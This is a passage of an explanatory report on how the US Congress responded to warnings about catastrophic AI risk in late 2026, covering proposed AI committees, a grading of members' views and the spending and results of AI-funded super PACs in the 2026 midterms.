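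After the Democrats won both chambers in November, the proposals became more ambitious. On November 20, the Associated Press reported that Senate Democrats were debating how best to establish guardrails early in the next Congress (*Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, 2026). The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, wanted senators and representatives to sit together on one committee, and was especially concerned about AI systems that automate AI research (*A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, 2026).

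Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, went further in December, calling for a joint committee of both parties and both chambers with "full power to pass laws" and oversee the industry (Slotkin, 2026). Her model was the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in 1946. It had nine senators and nine representatives, and no more than five from either chamber could belong to the same party.

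The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could send bills to both the House and the Senate, an unusual power for a joint committee. This let members from the two chambers settle their differences before either chamber voted. An AI committee with the same power could move much faster than a dozen separate committees.

The atomic committee promoted nuclear power as well as overseeing it, and critics came to see it as too close to the industry. Congress abolished it in 1977 and divided its work among other committees. A small group of legislators who become experts on AI could run into the same problem, because they would probably spend a lot of time with AI companies, which have much of the expertise.

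Slotkin also wanted an immediate pause on developing advanced models and building data centers, and an end to advanced chip sales to China (Popli, 2026, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*). "Republicans had their shot and they did absolutely nothing," she told Popli. Few Republicans will want to join a committee founded on the claim that their party failed. Slotkin may have judged that she needed Democratic support first, since Democrats will decide in January whether to create the committee.

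A smaller House group took a more conciliatory approach. Moran and two Democrats, George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, were launching the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in early December. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) describes it as the first congressional caucus specifically about the safety and security risks of advanced AI. Whitesides rejected what he called a "false choice" between doing nothing and banning AI.

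His remark distances the caucus from Sanders as much as from Trump, which may make it easier for Republicans to join. But a caucus cannot send a bill to the floor, and the Climate Solutions Caucus showed that membership can reveal little about later votes. The first useful test of the new group will be whether its members support the same bill when it imposes costs on AI companies.

By December 7, none of the four routes had produced a law. Newsweek reported that bills on subjects from copyright to kill switches were waiting in committee. Bills that have not passed expire when the new Congress begins in January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

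### How many members accept the danger

On November 19, Amram (2026) published *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, which counted the members who had spoken about catastrophic risk from AI. Amram gave each member a letter grade based on public statements and treated an A or a B as taking the risk seriously. Of the senators who will serve in the next Congress, 42 received an A or a B, as did 120 members of the House. Amram also recorded positions on four safety policy questions.

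Claude, Anthropic's AI model, first graded every member. Amram then checked the grades of nearly every senator and changed a few, but checked the House less thoroughly, so the House figure is less reliable. If Claude gave high grades to one in twenty of the House members who did not deserve them, and to all who did, about 17 of the 120 high grades would be mistakes.

The rating also covers catastrophes short of extinction. A senator may fear that terrorists will use AI to make a biological weapon but think humanity would recover. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat who got an A, said that advanced models "pose risks for all of humanity today," which leaves open how bad he expects the outcome to be. Charles Schumer, whom Van Hollen was challenging for the Senate Democratic leadership, got a B.

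The totals of 42 senators and 120 representatives are not broken down by party, so they cannot show on their own that the parties agree. Both are smaller than the majorities Democrats will hold in January, so in principle everyone counted could be a Democrat, though the statements by Hawley, Luna and Moran make that unlikely.

Zephaniah Roe's earlier survey, *What Washington Says About AGI* (January 2026), gives a rough starting point. It used one AI model to search for every member's statements about AI and another to score them. Few members had said anything that took artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual work) seriously, and those who had did not come mainly from one ideological side. Amram used a different scale and grader, so the two results can't be compared directly. Still, 42 senators is more than a few, and most of the change probably came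 after the summer's incidents and the September warnings.

Coxon's post seems to have made Congress feel more urgency without bringing it much closer to a remedy. More members now say that AI could cause a catastrophe, although the president has denied it and at least one senior Democrat privately dismissed the prediction. Members' proposals range from prison sentences for building superintelligence to letting company boards read audit reports. Support is broadest for a new committee that would decide on a remedy later, which even a member who thinks Coxon is wrong can accept.

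Solender offers a more hopeful comparison. After the COVID-19 pandemic and the January 6 attack on the Capitol, a divided Congress passed large laws on infrastructure, computer chips and guns with votes from both parties. But the gun law, the first major gun safety law in decades, came within weeks of a school massacre in Uvalde, Texas. Coxon described a disaster that had not happened, and none of the incidents in 2026 had killed people on that scale.

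A law will need more than Democratic votes. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, 18 more than Amram's total, and Trump can veto whatever passes. Amram thinks action in 2027 is feasible because Trump has never been firmly committed to particular policies and could change his position if enough voters wanted him to. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who is leaving the House, is more pessimistic. He wrote that technology executives draft the rules for their own industry and set up political committees to fund the politicians who vote on them, and that Congress would never "bite the hand that feeds it."

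## The 2026 midterm elections: AI safety money in both parties

Massie's complaint applies to only some of the AI money in the 2026 midterm elections, because people who wanted stricter rules had also set up super PACs. These committees may raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Two rival networks, Public First and Leading the Future, each had one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans. Public First hoped this structure would keep both parties concerned about AI safety.

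### Who paid

Two former members of Congress lead Public First. Democrat Brad Carson of Oklahoma runs Jobs and Democracy PAC, which supports Democrats, and Republican Chris Stewart of Utah runs Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans. A third super PAC can support either party. All three are tied to a nonprofit, Public First Action, which does not have to name its donors. Public First Action said it had raised $80 million as of late June (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026).

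Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) said that the nonprofit could not use either gift to influence an election. But paying for a group's educational work can free other donors' money for campaigns. Anthropic's employees also gave the super PACs about $3.2 million of their own money, including $1 million from Dario Amodei, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*.

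Citation Needed also reports that critics suspect Anthropic wants rules that would help its business. When it announced the first gift, Anthropic (2026) wrote that good governance would bring "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less." Both could be true, since a rule can burden a company and still help it by burdening its rivals more.

Leading the Future started earlier, in August 2025, and supports light regulation and a single national standard. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. By April 2026 the network said it had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). It backs Democrats through a super PAC called Think Big and Republicans through one called American Mission.

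The rival networks' policies overlap. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reports that both want protections for children, and that Carson would accept preemption if Congress passed comprehensive rules. Leading the Future also supported the final version of New York's RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to disclose their safety protocols and report incidents. But it spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, the state legislator who had pushed for a stronger version.

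### How the networks chose candidates

Public First Action sent candidates a questionnaire about transparency, children, jobs, whistleblowers, national security and the division of power between Washington and the states. Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026) reports that the group wanted to make AI a standard campaign topic. The group's first advertisements supported two Republican senators, Marsha Blackburn for her work on children's online safety and Pete Ricketts of Nebraska for trying to keep AI chips from foreign adversaries.

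Some of its other choices are harder to explain by policy. It supported Alex Mealer, a Texas Republican who told The Texas Tribune (2026) that she wanted uniform national rules and would help turn Trump's AI framework into law. That framework would have Congress override state AI laws, a step Public First Action opposed unless Congress enacted stronger safeguards. In Utah it supported Representative Celeste Maloy because she had "worked the issue" of AI regulation. Her primary opponent, Phil Lyman, suspected it supported her because Stewart had held the seat before her.

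Leading the Future mostly looked for candidates who already agreed with it, especially in open seats. Brian Roberts, a political scientist at the University of Texas, told the Tribune that the AI groups' approach was to elect "kindred spirits." Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice expected the spending to influence other politicians too, because they might fear angering an industry that could spend against them next time.

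### What the advertisements said

Most of the advertisements did not mention AI. Wieder reports in *'I got crushed'* that Public First's commercial for Maloy quoted Trump as saying that she "will never let you down," while its commercial for Val Hoyle, an Oregon Democrat, praised her for standing up to drug companies. NBC News found that an advertisement for Valerie Foushee, a Democratic representative from North Carolina, presented her as fighting immigration raids and Trump.

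Leading the Future did the same, calling one Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior" and promising that another would "promote and advance American innovation." Curi (2026) found in *Three questions that will define AI's political power* that the two networks had together spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races on advertising that "largely avoided" AI.

The main exception was Bores's campaign for Congress in Manhattan. Public First told voters that he "saw how dangerous unregulated AI could be," about as close as any of the reported advertisements came to warning of catastrophe. WYSU (2026) reports that one attack on him warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation." Another mentioned an earlier donation from a super PAC funded by the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried and asked, "Is that really who should be shaping AI safety for our kids?" The industry's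 network was using AI safety to attack an AI safety candidate, so it evidently did not think Manhattan Democrats disliked the cause.

Public First's leaders were blunter elsewhere. When the network launched, Carson spoke of guarding against "risks to our children, jobs, national security, and humanity" (quoted in danieleth, *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*). In its July announcement, Anthropic asked for a way to block AI models that pose "a serious risk of catastrophic harm." These warnings reached donors and candidates, but most voters heard about Trump, immigration or drug prices. This approach can elect sympathetic politicians in both parties, but it can't give them a mandate on AI or keep their voters interested in the issue.

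### Making the industry's money a liability

Other groups wanted the industry's support to hurt candidates politically. Guardrails Alliance, founded by Democratic organizers, has received money from AI workers and teachers' unions. Its stated goal was "to make AI money politically toxic" (Gage, 2026, *The AI factions*). Karthik Ganapathy and Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, lead a second group, Tomorrow Together. The campaign group Demand Progress published a tracker of Leading the Future's spending so that voters could see whom "the biggest AI Super PAC is buying," as a Demand Progress adviser put it to Common Dreams.

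The best-known attack of this kind came from Annie Andrews, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Darline Graham, took over the seat of her late brother, Lindsey Graham, in July. After Darline Graham said in a debate that "we need to build data centers," Andrews called her "Data Center Darline." A supporting advertisement said that "data centers are bankrolling her campaign, so they get no regulations," according to *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026).

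### The results

The table combines spending figures and vote shares from *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), and Citation Needed. The vote shares are from the morning after the election.

| Race | Main AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | Public First: about $15 million for Bores; Leading the Future: $8.1 million against him | Bores lost |
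| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Graham (R) | Graham lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Texas 35th | Public First: $1.5 million for Carlos De La Cruz (R) | De La Cruz lost |
| Alabama 2nd | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | Marques lost in November |
| Florida 25th | Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer (R); Leading the Future: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | Moskowitz won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
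| Colorado 8th | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Manny Rutinel (D) beat Evans |
| Montana 1st | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Flint lost, 45.7% to 51.5% |
| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary; Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost in November, 46.8% to 50.1% |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $274,000 for Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won, 50.3% to 43.7% |

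Public First also supported three Democrats who won: Brian Poindexter in Ohio, Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania and Scott Wiener in California. Mealer lost in Texas. Public First spent about $1.8 million supporting Maloy in Utah and Kevin Hern in Oklahoma, who ran in much safer Republican territory. The usual summary, that the network's Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost, leaves them out.

Leading the Future lost all three of the general-election races that Gage counts as competitive for it, those of Graham, Flint and Buckhout. That count is slightly too harsh because it excludes Moskowitz's five-point win, and because the money for Buckhout helped her win the primary it was meant for. The network's many other victories are little evidence of its power, since most came in safe seats. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated a few days before the election that only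 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

The Manhattan primary is poor evidence that AI money decides elections. More AI money supported Bores than opposed him, and he lost. Fortune (2026) noted that the winner, Micah Lasher, was already the favorite and had $10 million of help from Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the voters did not reject that cause. Carson claimed afterward that the fight had "raised AI safety as a salient issue." Adam Kovacevich, who heads a technology trade group, replied that "you only need to spin when you don't succeed," according to a press report reposted by Encode.

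### What the totals count

News reports put the cost of all this at anything from $72 million to $250 million. They were counting different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $72.3 million | Spending by AI-focused super PACs for or against candidates, in filings up to November 6 |
| $79 million | A separate count of AI super PAC spending, covering 68 House and Senate seats |
| $107 million | Money that AI super PACs had raised by August, when they had spent $55.5 million in federal races |
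| $112 million | Spending by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs together, in general-election races only |
| $250 million | Spending by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs together, including primaries |

Two figures could each be reported as "about $110 million," but they measure different things. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) reports $107 million raised, while *Election results* (White) reports $112 million spent, including spending by cryptocurrency groups. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) attributes about $170 million of the $250 million to the cryptocurrency industry. That leaves roughly $80 million for AI, which fits the narrower counts.

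According to Gage, groups that wanted stricter rules spent $44.4 million of the $72.3 million, and the industry's allies spent $27.9 million. The industry had raised more but held much of it back, and Leading the Future finished with over $20 million unspent. Stan reports that Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Money or the Democratic wave

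Democrats made large gains regardless of what the AI groups did. *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* (Friedman, 2026) reports that they took at least seven Senate seats from Republicans and that NBC projected they would hold at least 258 of the 435 House seats. Two of the Senate gains were in Iowa and Kansas, where AI groups had spent only $171,000 and $81,000, respectively, to help the Republicans. Andrews might therefore have won South Carolina even without her nickname for Graham.

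In a rough comparison, party predicted the results better than the networks' support did. Gage names thirteen general-election candidates whom one of the two networks supported. Guessing that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose would have been right for twelve, all but Ricketts. Guessing that Public First's candidates would win and Leading the Future's would lose would have been right for eight. The list is short and omits Leading the Future's safe seats, but it gives little sign that either network's support changed many results.

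The groups that attacked industry-friendly candidates have the same problem. All six of Tomorrow Together's targets and all five of Guardrails Alliance's lost. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio was on both lists, so the groups targeted ten people in total, nine of them Republicans. A Democratic wave could explain every defeat except that of Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat. A fairer test would compare the swing against the targeted Republicans with the swing against similar Republicans whom nobody attacked over AI.

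### Catastrophe or data centers

In NBC's exit poll, 56 percent of voters said that AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote. This is far higher than the share who had named AI as a top issue in earlier polls, partly because voters can call many issues major but can rank only one or two at the top. The question also combined AI with data centers, so people worried about extinction and people worried about their electricity bills could give the same answer.

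On the same day, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and went against the industry in 40. Almost half of the measures were in Ohio, and the industry's one win was in Harwood, North Dakota. The measures concerned buildings, power and water, not extinction. The votes also took place where opponents had already organized, so the results do not represent the whole country.

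By early September, candidates and outside groups had spent more than $45 million on advertisements that mentioned data centers, according to MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026). No comparable sum went to advertisements about loss of control over AI. Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats win.

Abdul El-Sayed's victory in Michigan's Senate race is the best evidence that a candidate could raise the larger danger and still win. He had called AI the most important issue of the election and proposed a ban on superintelligence. But he tied AI to jobs and the cost of living, and he too ran as a Democrat in a very good year for Democrats, so his victory does not show that the position won him votes.

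### Is AI safety becoming a Democratic cause?

If Public First's winners are mostly Democrats, AI safety may become a Democratic issue. The Republicans who lost would have been best placed to persuade their Republican colleagues. A wave election tends to unseat the members of the losing party who have most to gain from working with the other side, and the Climate Solutions Caucus lost many of its Republicans this way in 2018.

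Some Democrats want AI safety to be their party's issue. According to Gage, groups such as Guardrails Alliance aim to make Democrats the party that stands up to the AI industry. Rouhandeh found that AI-skeptic groups had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats. Former Obama and Biden officials have started a forum to shape the Democratic position on AI before 2028, according to Axios' *Obama-Biden alumni launch AI policy initiative* (2026).

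The money was less partisan than the results. In Florida's 25th district, the safety network supported the Republican and the industry network supported the Democrat. Citation Needed's tally, which predates some of the fall spending, shows that Public First had spent 67 percent of its money supporting Democrats, but nearly all of that went to Bores. In the other races, it had spent about $6.5 million supporting Republicans and $2.4 million supporting Democrats. A Republican strategist could conclude that safety money did not protect the party's candidates, though industry money did not protect Graham or Flint either.

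Republican voters also have objections to the industry. The conservative Washington Examiner's *Over 70% of people hate local AI data centers* (2026) called data centers "quite literally the worst" and cited a Gallup poll that found opposition across the political spectrum. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) reported that candidates of both parties were backing away from projects their leaders had courted. Husted, who had welcomed data centers to Ohio, sponsored a bill to stop households from paying for the power lines the centers need. The gap between the parties is wider among politicians. On *Newsweek*'s five-point scale, where 5 means strong support for data centers, Republicans in Congress average 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

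Two days after the election, Sean Spicer, Trump's first White House press secretary, argued in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* that his party had to compete on AI (Spicer, 2026). He proposed writing Trump's accord with the AI companies into law so that Republicans could win the issue by 2028. Spicer is one columnist and does not speak for the party, and Trump had called the danger a hoax in September. Because the accord leaves companies to set their own standards, a law based on it would probably be weaker than most Democrats want. If Republicans followed his advice, both parties would accept that AI needs controlling but disagree about how, as they long did about nuclear weapons.
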